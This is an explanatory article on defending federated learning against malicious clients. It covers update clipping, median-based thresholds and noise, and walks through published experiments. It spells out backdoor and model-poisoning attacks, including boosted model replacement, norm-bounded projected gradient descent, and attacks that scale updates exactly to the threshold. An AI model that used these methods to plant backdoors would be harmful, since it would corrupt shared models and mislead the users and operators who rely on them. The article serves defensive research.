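# Norm clipping and added noise as defenses against malicious clients in federated learning

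## Federated averaging and the damage one malicious client can do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. The usual example is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. The best training data for it is what people actually type, which few people want to upload. So each phone trains a copy of the model on its own text and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server averages the changes from many phones and applies the average to the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced and named federated learning, and called the participating devices clients. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner et al., 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and counts the 2016 algorithm, federated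 averaging (FedAvg), and its variants among the most popular in practice.

The server never sees a client's data and normally cannot check that the client trained as instructed. A malicious client can therefore send numbers that damage the model for everyone. One of the defenses that require the least computation is for the server to shrink any contribution that is too large, and it may also add a little random noise to the average. With enough noise, these two steps also give a formal privacy guarantee. Size matters because the server averages the contributions, so a larger one can change the model more.

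### One round of FedAvg

Training runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) splits a typical round into five steps. First, the server picks some of the available clients; a phone may check in only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, the chosen clients download the current global model and a training program. Third, each client runs the program on its own data. In FedAvg, the program uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on one small batch of examples at a time. Fourth, the server collects and combines the results. Fifth, it updates the global model. The next round starts from the new model with a new selection of clients. A typical phone application needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each.

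McMahan and colleagues wrote the combining step as an average of the clients' models. It is more convenient to average the changes. Let $w_t$ be the list of the global model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and let $\Delta_k$ be client $k$'s *update*: the model that the client returns minus the model that it received. The rule, in the form that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, use, is

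$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

where $S_t$ is the set of clients chosen for the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $\eta$ is the server learning rate, which sets how far the model moves along the average update. With $\eta = 1$ the new global model is exactly the weighted average of the clients' models, which is the original FedAvg. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, derived this equivalence and pointed out that, once the average appears as a step, other step lengths are possible too.

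A malicious client can also exploit the weights $n_k$, because the server weights each update in proportion to the number of examples the client reports and doesn't verify that number. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) presents an attack in which a malicious client overstates the size of its data set. If one of 30 clients claims a hundred times as many examples as each of the others, its share of the average rises from 1/30 to 100/129, or about 78%, without any change in the update it sends. Giving all clients equal weight prevents this, while limiting the size of updates does not. The calculations from here on assume equal weights.

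### Phones and organizations

How much one client matters depends a lot on who the clients are. In *cross-device* federated learning, they are phones or similar devices. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) puts their number between a few thousand and several billion, of which the server samples only a small fraction in each round. In *cross-silo* federated learning, the clients are at most about a hundred organizations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them normally take part in every round.

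If a server randomly selects 1,000 phones per round from a population of ten million, a scale that Sun and colleagues consider realistic for mobile devices, each phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection in a round. Even a long training run of 10,000 rounds would pick a given phone only about once. A malicious bank in a consortium of 30, by contrast, participates in every round. Avent and colleagues accordingly remark that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in the cross-device setting but have enormous impact in the cross-silo one. The cross-device claim assumes that a single appearance does little harm, which is not safe to assume when the server takes a plain average.

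### What attackers want and what they control

An *untargeted attack* is meant to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A *backdoor* makes the model give the attacker's answer on certain chosen inputs and behave normally elsewhere. For example, an image classifier might label green cars as birds and get every other car right. Sun and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Some backdoors respond to a pattern of pixels that the attacker has to add to the image. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) mostly studies backdoors triggered by an ordinary feature of the scene or sentence, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the input when the model is used.

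The line between the two aims can blur. Avent and colleagues note that an attack that spoils the model for everyone except a small group of clients falls somewhere between them. Researchers also disagree somewhat about which kind of attack is harder to detect. Sun and colleagues hold that untargeted attacks are easier to detect because overall performance drops, while the operator seldom knows which inputs a backdoor affects. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a drop of a few percentage points can go unnoticed for a long time, because the operator has never seen the undamaged model and so has no reliable benchmark. Both points seem right, since they concern untargeted attacks of different strengths.

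Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. In *data poisoning*, the client trains as instructed but on corrupted data, such as images with false labels. In *model poisoning*, the attacker controls the client's software and can send any update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues specify that this attacker controls the local data, the training procedure and its settings, and the weights the client submits, and can change all of these from one round to the next. The attacker does not control the server's averaging or anything that honest clients do. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still sorts attacks by the same aims and capabilities.

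Model poisoning is at least as strong as data poisoning, since corrupted data does harm only through the update it produces, and a model poisoner could send that same update directly. A data poisoner cannot always produce the updates that a model poisoner can send. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no training data can produce a gradient of 50, but a model poisoner can submit that value directly. Model poisoning requires the attacker to break into the device, whereas a data poisoner only has to feed it bad examples. For that reason, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share of compromised clients at no more than 0.01% for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning.

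In some deployments the server cannot inspect individual updates, because a cryptographic protocol called *secure aggregation* hides them and reveals only their sum. The server therefore cannot tell whether any one update was abnormal, or which client sent it. In the basic version, described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every masked update looks like random numbers, but the masks cancel in the sum. Google uses secure aggregation in training language models for its Gboard keyboard, according to Daly and colleagues. Enforcing a size limit under secure aggregation requires additional tools, such as cryptographic proofs that an update is small enough.

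### Why a plain average has no defense

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious participant can make an average come out as anything it likes. ("Byzantine" is the term in distributed computing for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.) They considered machines that send gradients to a server, but the algebra carries over to updates. Suppose the server computes $\lambda_1 V_1 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n$, where the $V_i$ are the vectors it receives and the $\lambda_i$ are fixed weights other than zero. The last participant wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

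$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

and the sum is $U$. The proof needs nothing more than this substitution, and it covers every weighted average as well as the plain one. Changing the weights is no help unless the server can set the malicious participant's weight to zero, and for that it would have to know which participant is malicious.

The formula does require the attacker to know what everyone else is sending, and in federated learning it usually doesn't. The practical attack drops the part that depends on the others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call it *model replacement*. The attacker first trains a model $w^*$ that contains the backdoor. The change it wants is $w^* - w_t$. If it sends just that, averaging with the honest updates dilutes the change until little of it remains. So it multiplies by a boost factor $\beta$ chosen to undo the dilution:

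$$\Delta_1 = \beta\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}{\eta\, n_1}$$

With 30 equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of 1, $\beta$ is 30. The attacker multiplies its update by 30, the server divides it by 30 when averaging, and the global model moves by the full intended change. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) uses the same method, called explicit boosting, with a factor equal to one over the malicious client's weight in the average.

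The attacker needs a larger boost when the server learning rate is smaller. In the image task of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, ten clients took part in each round, but the server moved the model only a tenth of the way along their average update, so the factor was 100 rather than 10. An attacker who does not know these settings can raise the factor from round to round and watch how well the backdoor works. The factor also does not have to be exact. In the example with 30 clients, a factor of 15 still moves the model by half of the intended change. If three malicious clients take part in the same round, they can share the boost by using a factor of 10 each.

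What remains after the attack is the contribution of the honest clients. Putting the boosted update into the FedAvg rule gives

$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \eta \, \frac{\sum_{k \neq 1} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

so the new global model is the attacker's model plus whatever the others added in that round. Imagine a model with a single parameter, currently at 2, which the attacker wants at 5. The intended change is 3 and the boosted update is 90.

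| Updates of the 29 honest clients | New value if the attacker sends 3 | New value if the attacker sends 90 |
|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 3.07 | 5.97 |
| All +0.1 | 2.20 | 5.10 |
| Fifteen at +1, fourteen at −1 | 2.13 | 5.03 |

The first row resembles early training, when the honest clients still have something to learn and their updates point in the same direction. The attacker overshoots its target by almost a third of the intended change, and in a real network with millions of parameters such an error could well ruin the backdoor or the model's ordinary accuracy. In the second row, the model has nearly converged, honest updates are small, and the attacker hits its target almost exactly. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason the attack works best near convergence.

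The third row is there because Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain the same fact differently. They say honest updates need not be small, since clients have different data and their models may stay far from the global one, but the updates start to cancel out near convergence. This difference matters little to the attacker, who is affected only by the sum of the updates, but it matters more to a server that tries to recognize an attack by its size. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes the two cases: when clients' data agree, their individual updates shrink along with the average, but when the data conflict, the average goes to zero while the individual updates stay large or even grow. Reddi and colleagues likewise observe that the drift of local models away from the global optimum does not vanish if clients keep a constant learning rate. So "honest updates are small near convergence"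 is a fair approximation only when clients have similar data.

### The length of a boosted update

An update is a vector with one entry for each model parameter. The standard measure of its size is the L2 norm, or ordinary vector length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_d^2}$$

In a model with three parameters, the update $(0.3, -0.4, 1.2)$ has norm 1.3, because the squares 0.09, 0.16 and 1.44 add up to 1.69. Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies its norm by the same number and does not change its direction. If an attacker wants this update to be the change to the model, then in a round with 30 equally weighted clients it has to send 30 times the update, $(9, -12, 36)$, whose norm is 39.

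An honest client that moved its own copy of the model just as far would send an update of norm 1.3. The attacker's update is 30 times as long, entirely because of the boost. Sun and colleagues base their defense on the observation that boosted attacks are likely to produce updates with large norms, and that anyone who holds an update can compute its norm without knowing anything about the data behind it.

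## Clipping each client's update to a maximum norm

To clip an update is to shrink it when its norm exceeds a set limit, the *threshold*, and otherwise to leave it alone. For an update $\Delta$ and a threshold $M$,

$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta, M) = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\|\Delta\|_2}\right)$$

If the update's norm is at most $M$, the scaling factor is 1 and the update doesn't change. If the norm is larger, multiplying the update by $M/\|\Delta\|_2$ reduces its norm to exactly $M$. The threshold is also written as $S$, $C$ or $\tau$ in some papers. *Norm bounding* is the defense in which the server enforces a threshold on every client's update and then averages the results.

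If the threshold is 3, the honest update $(0.3, -0.4, 1.2)$, which has norm 1.3, passes unchanged. The boosted copy, $(9, -12, 36)$, has norm 39, so the server multiplies it by 3/39 and gets roughly $(0.69, -0.92, 2.77)$. After the server divides by the 30 clients, this update moves the model by a distance of 0.1 instead of the 1.3 the attacker wanted.

In the one-parameter example, the same threshold cuts the boosted update from 90 to 3, the value the attacker would have sent without boosting.

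### Related rules that are easy to confuse with clipping

Several other rules limit the size of what a client contributes, and papers don't always distinguish between them. The table shows the results of applying five of them to three updates. For per-layer clipping, the first two entries count as one layer and the third as another.

| Rule | Small honest update (0.3, −0.4, 1.2) | Large honest update (3, 0, 4) | Boosted update (9, −12, 36) |
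|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping to norm 3 | unchanged | (1.8, 0, 2.4) | (0.69, −0.92, 2.77) |
| Rejecting norms above 3 | unchanged | discarded | discarded |
| Normalizing to norm 3 | (0.69, −0.92, 2.77) | (1.8, 0, 2.4) | (0.69, −0.92, 2.77) |
| Clipping each layer to norm 2.12 | unchanged | (2.12, 0, 2.12) | (1.27, −1.70, 2.12) |
| Capping each entry at 3 | unchanged | (3, 0, 3) | (3, −3, 3) |

The server can reject any update whose norm exceeds $M$. Sun and colleagues begin with this rule and then replace it with clipping, arguing that the two are equivalent if the attacker knows the threshold. This is true for the attacker, who can contribute any vector of norm up to $M$ under either rule, and only those vectors. An attacker who knows $M$ has no reason to send a longer update, since the server would either discard it or scale it down to norm $M$.

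Clipping and rejection affect honest clients differently, since these clients don't adjust their training to the threshold. The large honest update in the table has norm 5. Clipping keeps 60% of its length, while rejection discards it. Rejection can also help the attacker slightly. If the server discards ten honest updates out of 30 and averages the rest, the attacker's share of the average rises from 1/30 to 1/20. The two methods also differ when an attacker doesn't know the threshold and sends an update that exceeds it. Rejection discards that update, while clipping shortens it to length $M$ and still includes it. Sun and colleagues mention that a server could choose $M$ at random so that the attacker doesn't know it, but they test the harder case in which the attacker does.

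*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) combines clipping with rejection. Every client knows the bound in advance, and honest clients clip their own updates to fit it. The server discards any update that exceeds the bound, so only clients that ignore it lose their contributions.

*On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (Das, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) proposes normalizing updates instead of clipping them. It rescales each update $\Delta$ to $\Delta \cdot C/\|\Delta\|_2$, so that its length is always the threshold $C$. This lengthens short updates and shortens long ones, and it matches clipping only when every update is at least as long as $C$. The paper proposes this because, with clipping, the noise required for privacy eventually drowns out honest updates. The updates shrink during training, but the noise depends on $C$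 and stays the same size.

Normalizing can reduce an attacker's influence, though Das and colleagues did not propose it for that purpose. Suppose 29 honest clients send updates of norm 1.3 and one attacker sends an update of norm 3. With clipping at 3, the attacker's update makes up about 7% of the sum of the norms. With normalizing, it makes up 1/30, or 3.3%. But normalizing also gives a client with almost nothing to correct as much weight as one whose data the model fits badly.

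*Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows why a client should clip its update rather than the whole model it sends back. A model's parameters are typically much larger than one round's change to them, so clipping the model requires a larger threshold. Worse, the server can never reach a model whose norm exceeds that threshold. In a version of the paper's counterexample, the model has a single parameter, the threshold is 1, and three clients have data that favor the values −0.5, −0.5 and 7. The best compromise under squared error is 2, but the average of three numbers that are each at most 1 cannot exceed 1. Clipping the updates avoids this limit because many short steps can still lead to a distant model.

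*Gradient clipping* happens earlier, during the client's training, when the client clips the norm of each gradient before taking a step. Zhang and colleagues note that this amounts to clipping the update only when the client takes one step per round. Over many steps, the gradient threshold limits the update only loosely. If a client takes 25 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and clips each gradient to norm 1, its update can have any norm up to $25 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 2.5$.

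The more serious difference is that the clients do the clipping in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, by Tao, Zhang and colleagues. Honest clients clip their gradients, or a running average of them called momentum, to limit the extreme values that sometimes arise from ordinary data. A malicious client can skip that step, so gradient clipping by itself would be no defense against model poisoning. Tao and colleagues therefore rely on a separate rule at the server to deal with malicious clients.

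**Per-layer clipping.** The layers of a neural network can receive changes of very different sizes, so a server may prefer to give each one its own threshold. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, compare this with *flat* clipping, which treats all layers as one long vector. If the layers have thresholds $S_1, \dots, S_m$, the whole update has norm at most

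$$S = \sqrt{S_1^2 + \dots + S_m^2}$$

The simplest choice is to give each of the $m$ layers the threshold $S/\sqrt{m}$, which is 2.12 for two layers and an overall limit of 3. Per-layer clipping then guarantees the same overall limit as clipping the whole update, but it can change the update's direction. In the table, the boosted update's two layers start with norms of 15 and 36, and both are clipped to 2.12.

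The L-infinity norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries, so a bound on it limits each parameter's change separately. Lycklama and colleagues support this bound as well as the L2 bound because it takes less work to check when encryption hides the updates. A client only has to prove that each entry lies in a certain range, whereas for an L2 bound it must also prove that the sum of the squared entries is within a limit.

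In a model with $d$ parameters, an L-infinity bound of $B$ allows an L2 norm as large as $B\sqrt{d}$. One network that Lycklama and colleagues use has about 19,000 parameters, so a cap of 0.1 per entry would allow an L2 norm of nearly 14. To keep the L2 norm within 3 using a per-entry cap, the server would have to lower the cap to about 0.02, which would prevent an honest client from making a large change to a few parameters. An L2 bound allows such changes, and Lycklama and colleagues give this as the reason robustness research often uses it.

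**Centered clipping.** Ordinary clipping measures how far an update is from zero. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, measure its distance from a reference point $v$ instead, by default the combined result of the previous round. The server computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|_2}\right)$$

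where $x_i$ is the vector from participant $i$ and $\tau$ is the threshold. It can repeat the step with the new value as the reference, although Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass was often enough. With $v = 0$ and a single pass, the formula reduces to ordinary clipping and averaging.

A good reference point permits a much smaller threshold. Suppose 30 clients train one parameter, and all honest updates are between 9 and 11. Ordinary clipping needs a threshold of 11 to leave them intact, and an attacker who sends −11 in place of an honest 10 lowers the average by 21/30, or 0.7. Clipping around 10 needs a threshold of only 1, so the attacker can lower the average by at most 1/30. The advantage depends on the honest updates being close together. Karimireddy and colleagues prove an error bound for up to 10% malicious clients, but they assume that all honest clients draw their data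 from the same distribution, which is rarely true of phones or hospitals.

### What the threshold guarantees in one round

Suppose $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious, and write $c_k$ for the clipped update of client $k$. The malicious clients' part of the average satisfies

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\ \text{malicious}} c_k\right\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\ \text{malicious}} \|c_k\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{mM}{n}$$

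The first inequality is the triangle inequality: a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. The second holds because no clipped update is longer than $M$. The malicious clients reach the limit exactly if they all send the same vector of length $M$. A server learning rate other than 1 multiplies this limit.

With 30 clients and a threshold of 3, one attacker can shift the average by at most 0.1 per round, and three attackers by at most 0.3. One attacker among 1,000 phones can shift it by at most 0.003. These limits hold regardless of the attacker's skill, data or knowledge of the other updates, which is a large improvement on the plain average, where a single client can produce any result. Karimireddy and colleagues give the same argument in outline. If a share $\delta$ of participants is malicious and the server clips to radius $\rho$, the malicious participants can shift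 the mean by at most $\delta\rho$.

The formula describes what malicious clients add to the average, but replacing an honest client with a malicious one can change the average by more. If the honest client would have sent a vector of length 3 and the attacker sends one of the same length in the opposite direction, the average changes by 0.2. The formula also applies only when all clients have equal weight. A client that gains 78% of the weight by overstating how much data it has can still move the model by about 2.3 in a round.

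### Speed, distance and direction

Clipping each round's update does little to limit how far an attacker can move the model over many rounds. With a limit of 0.1 per round, an attacker who takes part in 100 rounds and always pushes in the same direction can contribute a total displacement of $100 \times 0.1 = 10$. The original attack needed a displacement of only 1.3 in the three-parameter model, which takes 13 rounds at this limit, and 3 in the one-parameter model, which takes 30.

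This sum ignores the honest clients, whose updates may undo some of the displacement. As a rough model, suppose that in every round they undo a fixed fraction $r$ of the accumulated displacement, while the attacker adds another 0.1. The displacement then levels off at $0.1/r$. If honest clients undo 5% per round, it never exceeds 2. If they have no data on the inputs that the attacker is targeting, $r$ is close to zero and the displacement keeps growing. So how well a given threshold protects against a persistent attacker depends heavily on the other clients' data.

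The protection from clipping also depends on how often the attacker participates. A malicious bank in a consortium of 30 participates in all 100 rounds and can contribute the full 10. In a system with 1,000 phones per round, a given phone may participate only once during training, which limits its contribution to 0.003. Even if 0.01% of the phones are malicious, the realistic maximum according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, their combined contribution averages at most 0.0003 per round, or 0.03 over 100 rounds. The same clipping formula is therefore a much stronger defense for the phones than for the banks.

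Karimireddy and colleagues prove that slow attacks are a problem for a broad class of defenses. Honest gradients vary randomly from batch to batch, and an attacker can hide a small, consistent push inside that variation. Over many rounds, the pushes accumulate while the random variation averages out. The theorem covers any method, including norm bounding, whose result stays the same if participants swap identities between rounds. For every such method there is a learning problem, even a simple bowl-shaped one, on which some error remains no matter how long training continues. That error is at least proportional to the malicious share and to the variance of the honest gradients.

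Their remedy is to have each participant send a running average of its gradients over many rounds. Honest averages vary less than single gradients, so an attacker's consistent push stands out. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, even centered clipping lost considerable accuracy to such an attack until they added this averaging. However, the remedy requires the same participants to return round after round, which most phones don't do.

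Clipping also doesn't change an update's direction, because it multiplies every entry by the same positive number. For example, $(0.69, -0.92, 2.77)$ points in the same direction as $(9, -12, 36)$. An attacker therefore still controls the direction of its update, even though clipping limits the length.

The attacker can do better still by planning for the threshold, since the direction toward a distant backdoored model that works well may be a poor choice for a short step. Sun and colleagues therefore use a *norm-bounded* attack. With a boost factor of 30 and a threshold of 3, the attacker may move its copy of the model at most 3/30 = 0.1 from the global model before boosting. It uses projected gradient descent, which means that it trains on the backdoor data for a while, pulls the copy back to within 0.1 of the global model if it has moved further, and repeats. It then multiplies the change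 by 30. The resulting update has norm at most 3, so the server's clipping doesn't change it.

### The 2019 test on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues ran the first substantial test of norm bounding against an attacker of this sort. They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits sorted by writer, and treated each of 3,383 writers as a client with about 100 images. The model was a five-layer image classifier with two convolutional layers. In every round the server picked 30 clients, and each trained on its own data for five epochs with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1. The server learning rate was 1.

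The attacker wanted the model to read certain sevens as ones. Sun and colleagues chose target writers, 30 in the main experiments, and the backdoor consisted only of the roughly 300 sevens those writers had produced. Unlike in earlier experiments, honest clients could have correctly labeled examples of the attacked inputs, which makes the test more realistic and the attacker's task harder.

Sun and colleagues tried two shares of malicious clients, 3.3% and 0.33%, or about 113 and 11 of the 3,383 people. With random selection, the number of attackers varies from round to round, and at the higher share a little over a third of the rounds would have none. In the fixed schedule, exactly one attacker appeared in every round at the 3.3% share and in every tenth round at the 0.33% share. The two schedules gave similar results, but the fixed one worked slightly better for the attacker, so they used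 it for the remaining experiments.

The backdoor did well when the attacker's share was 3.3% and became much less effective when it dropped below 1%, both without any defense and with a loose threshold of 10. With the threshold at 10, Sun and colleagues also compared backdoors built from 10, 20, 30 and 50 target writers, and found that the larger ones were harder to plant. With more target writers, a model of fixed size has more exceptions to memorize, and honest clients hold more examples that contradict them.

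One attacker took part in every round of the threshold comparison. In most rounds, 90% of the honest clients' updates had a norm below 2.

| Threshold | Most the attacker can add per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | Attack mitigated, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy |
| 5 | 0.17 | Threshold alone does not stop the attack |
| 10 | 0.33 | Backdoor succeeds at this attacker share |

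The middle column is the threshold divided by 30. Sun and colleagues give the same three figures as the attacker's limits before boosting. (Their printed formula sums the clipped updates without dividing by the number of clients, but these figures only make sense for an average.) Honest updates were rarely long enough to be clipped at the threshold of 3, which is why it reduced accuracy so little. At that threshold, the attacker could send an update only about one and a half times as long as the longer honest ones, and the updates from 29 honest clients counteracted it. At a threshold of 10, it could send one five times as long. Sun and colleagues also found that a little Gaussian noise weakened the attack at the threshold of 5.

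The test put an attacker in every round, which was hard on the defense because it corresponds to a malicious share more than 300 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues regard as realistic for phones. In most other respects the test was fairly easy. It covered one data set, one small network and one kind of backdoor, which targeted a common digit that nearly every honest client can help to correct. It did not include untargeted attacks.

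Sun and colleagues pointed out that projected gradient descent may not be the best attack. An attacker might construct the worst possible update of the permitted length directly, or plan a sequence of updates over several rounds. They also left open how the size of the network affects the result and offered no method for choosing the threshold. They found that a value of 3 worked by comparing several values against a known attack, which the operator of a real system cannot do.

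Lycklama and colleagues later repeated the task of turning sevens into ones, with the same 3,383 clients and 30 per round but a different network and stronger attacks. Besides projected gradient descent, they tried *Neurotoxin*, which hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change, and *Anticipate*, which simulates future rounds and chooses the update that will best survive them. Without a bound, one client could plant the backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30. An L2 bound of 4 stopped all three attacks when the attacker had only one round. Without a bound, an attacker present in every round kept backdoor accuracy, the share of chosen inputs misclassified as the attacker intended, above 95%. A bound of 1 stopped this attacker with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 10 was too loose to do so.

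These thresholds are not directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, because honest updates were shorter in the later experiment. Judging by other figures that Lycklama and colleagues report, the median norm of honest updates was between about 0.16 and 0.57, so a bound of 1 is not especially strict. The repeat largely supports the original finding for this task, even against better attacks. It also shows that limiting each client's influence protects less well when there are more attackers. With a threshold that followed the size of honest updates, the backdoor's accuracy stayed near zero when attackers made up 6.6% or less of each round's clients, but passed 50% when they made up 26.7%.

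The 2019 result does not extend to backdoors in general, and later work has superseded it. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one malicious client among 20 reached a backdoor accuracy of 90% against norm bounding on CIFAR-10, compared with nearly 100% without a defense. The client scaled each malicious update to exactly the threshold. Ordinary accuracy stayed at 88%, so an operator who watched only that figure would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Fenaux and colleagues found that the attack succeeded at every threshold that still let the model learn properly, and that a threshold low enough to stop it would greatly reduce accuracy.

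## Fixed thresholds, medians and tracked quantiles

A threshold of 3 suited the digit classifier in the 2019 test, but an operator can infer almost nothing from it about the right threshold for another model. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) measured the norms of honest updates on six federated learning tasks. In the table, the low end is the lowest value of the norms' 10th percentile during training, and the high end is the highest value of their 90th percentile.

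| Task | Client learning rate | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.1 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| Recognizing handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 0.032 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Compressing and reconstructing EMNIST images | 3.2 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Predicting the next character in Shakespeare | 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| Predicting the next word in Stack Overflow posts | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
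| Predicting the tags of Stack Overflow posts | 320 | 16 | 135 |

A threshold of 3 would clip few or no honest updates in the first five tasks and all or nearly all in the sixth. Andrew and colleagues attribute the differences to the model's architecture, the loss function, the amount of data on each device and the clients' learning rate, among other things. None of these predicts the norm by itself. The last two tasks use posts from the same website, yet their norms differ by a factor of 50 or more. The two EMNIST tasks have nearly the same norms, although their learning rates differ by a factor of 100.

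### Why a fixed threshold grows looser

The right threshold also changes during training. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) plotted the average norm of honest updates, which fell in later rounds on all three data sets. In the digit experiments of Lycklama and colleagues, the median honest norm ranged from about 0.16 to 0.57. A fixed threshold of 1 therefore let an attacker send an update 1.7 times as long as the median honest one when the median was highest, and about 6 times as long when it was lowest. Norms tend to be lowest late in training, which is also when boosted attacks work best.

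Norms don't always fall, though. Shulgin and Richtárik (2024), in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping*, point out that the norms Andrew and colleagues measured follow a different curve on each task and sometimes rise. Norms can also change differently across layers of the same network. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with clipping and noise, using one central data set rather than data spread across clients. Gradients were small in every layer at first, but later grew large in the layers near the input. The classifier reached 67.8% accuracy with a separate fixed threshold for each layer, compared with 73.9% when a single fixed threshold applied to the whole gradient. Thresholds that followed each layer's norms eliminated this drop in accuracy.

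Sometimes the operator knows in advance how the norms will change. Many training runs start with a low client learning rate and raise it gradually, and honest updates have small norms while the rate is low. *SparseFed* (2021) therefore scales the threshold in proportion to the current learning rate, so a threshold of 3 at a rate of 0.1 becomes 0.3 at a rate of 0.01. Clients can't manipulate this rule as long as the server sets the learning rate, but the threshold doesn't adjust to changes in the norms that have other causes.

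### The median of each round

The server can instead set the threshold from the updates it receives. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) set each round's threshold to the median norm of that round's unclipped updates. Suppose five clients send updates with norms 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 2 and 39. The median is 1.3, so the server clips the last two to 1.3. The mean is 8.7, almost entirely because of the one extreme update, and using it as the threshold would leave the other four unclipped.

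Geyer and colleagues used the threshold for privacy, not defense. The noise that hides each client's contribution has to grow with the threshold, so they wanted a low threshold that still preserved most of what clients sent, and they chose the median of the clients' norms. But the median depends on the clients' data, and they computed it without any privacy protection. They concede that this strictly violates the privacy guarantee, argue that the median reveals little, and leave a private version to future work. A server that clips only to limit attackers doesn't have this problem, though it still has to learn every client's norm.

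FLAME, the defense of Nguyen and colleagues, also clips to the median, but the server first compares the directions of the updates and discards those that point away from the majority. It then clips the remaining updates to the median norm of all the updates, including the discarded ones. FLAME also adds noise in proportion to this threshold. The median includes the discarded updates because the filter makes mistakes. Suppose 5 of 11 clients are malicious and the filter wrongly accepts 4 of them along with only 2 honest clients. The attackers would control a median over those six, but the median over all eleven must lie between the smallest and largest honest norms.

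An honest majority keeps the median threshold within the range of honest norms, but attackers can still move it within that range. Nguyen and colleagues' claim that the adversary cannot influence the threshold is therefore too strong.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) adds a second bound to this scheme. Honest updates that pass the filter are usually shorter than the median, so a malicious update clipped to the median could still be longer than many of them. The framework therefore shrinks updates that are too long to a smaller bound. It also does this to honest updates that are long because the client's data are unusual.

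*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) clips to the median of the norms from all rounds so far. One unusual round then has little effect on the threshold, but the threshold lags when norms fall. If the typical norm drops steadily from 2 to 1 over 100 rounds, the median over all rounds is still about 1.5 at the end, 50% above the current norm.

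### Static and median-based bounds compared

Lycklama and colleagues tested fixed and median-based thresholds against the same attackers. Their median-based threshold is the current median norm times a multiplier, which they set to 1.5. The attacker tried to get sevens classified as ones on Federated-MNIST and green cars classified as birds on CIFAR-10, where each round had 40 clients. One malicious client took part in every round.

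| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold that slowed training needlessly | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fixed threshold that stopped the backdoor at little cost | 1 | 5 |
| Fixed threshold that was too loose | 10 | 30 |
| Range of the threshold at 1.5 times the median | 0.24 to 0.86 | 1.96 to 2.81 |

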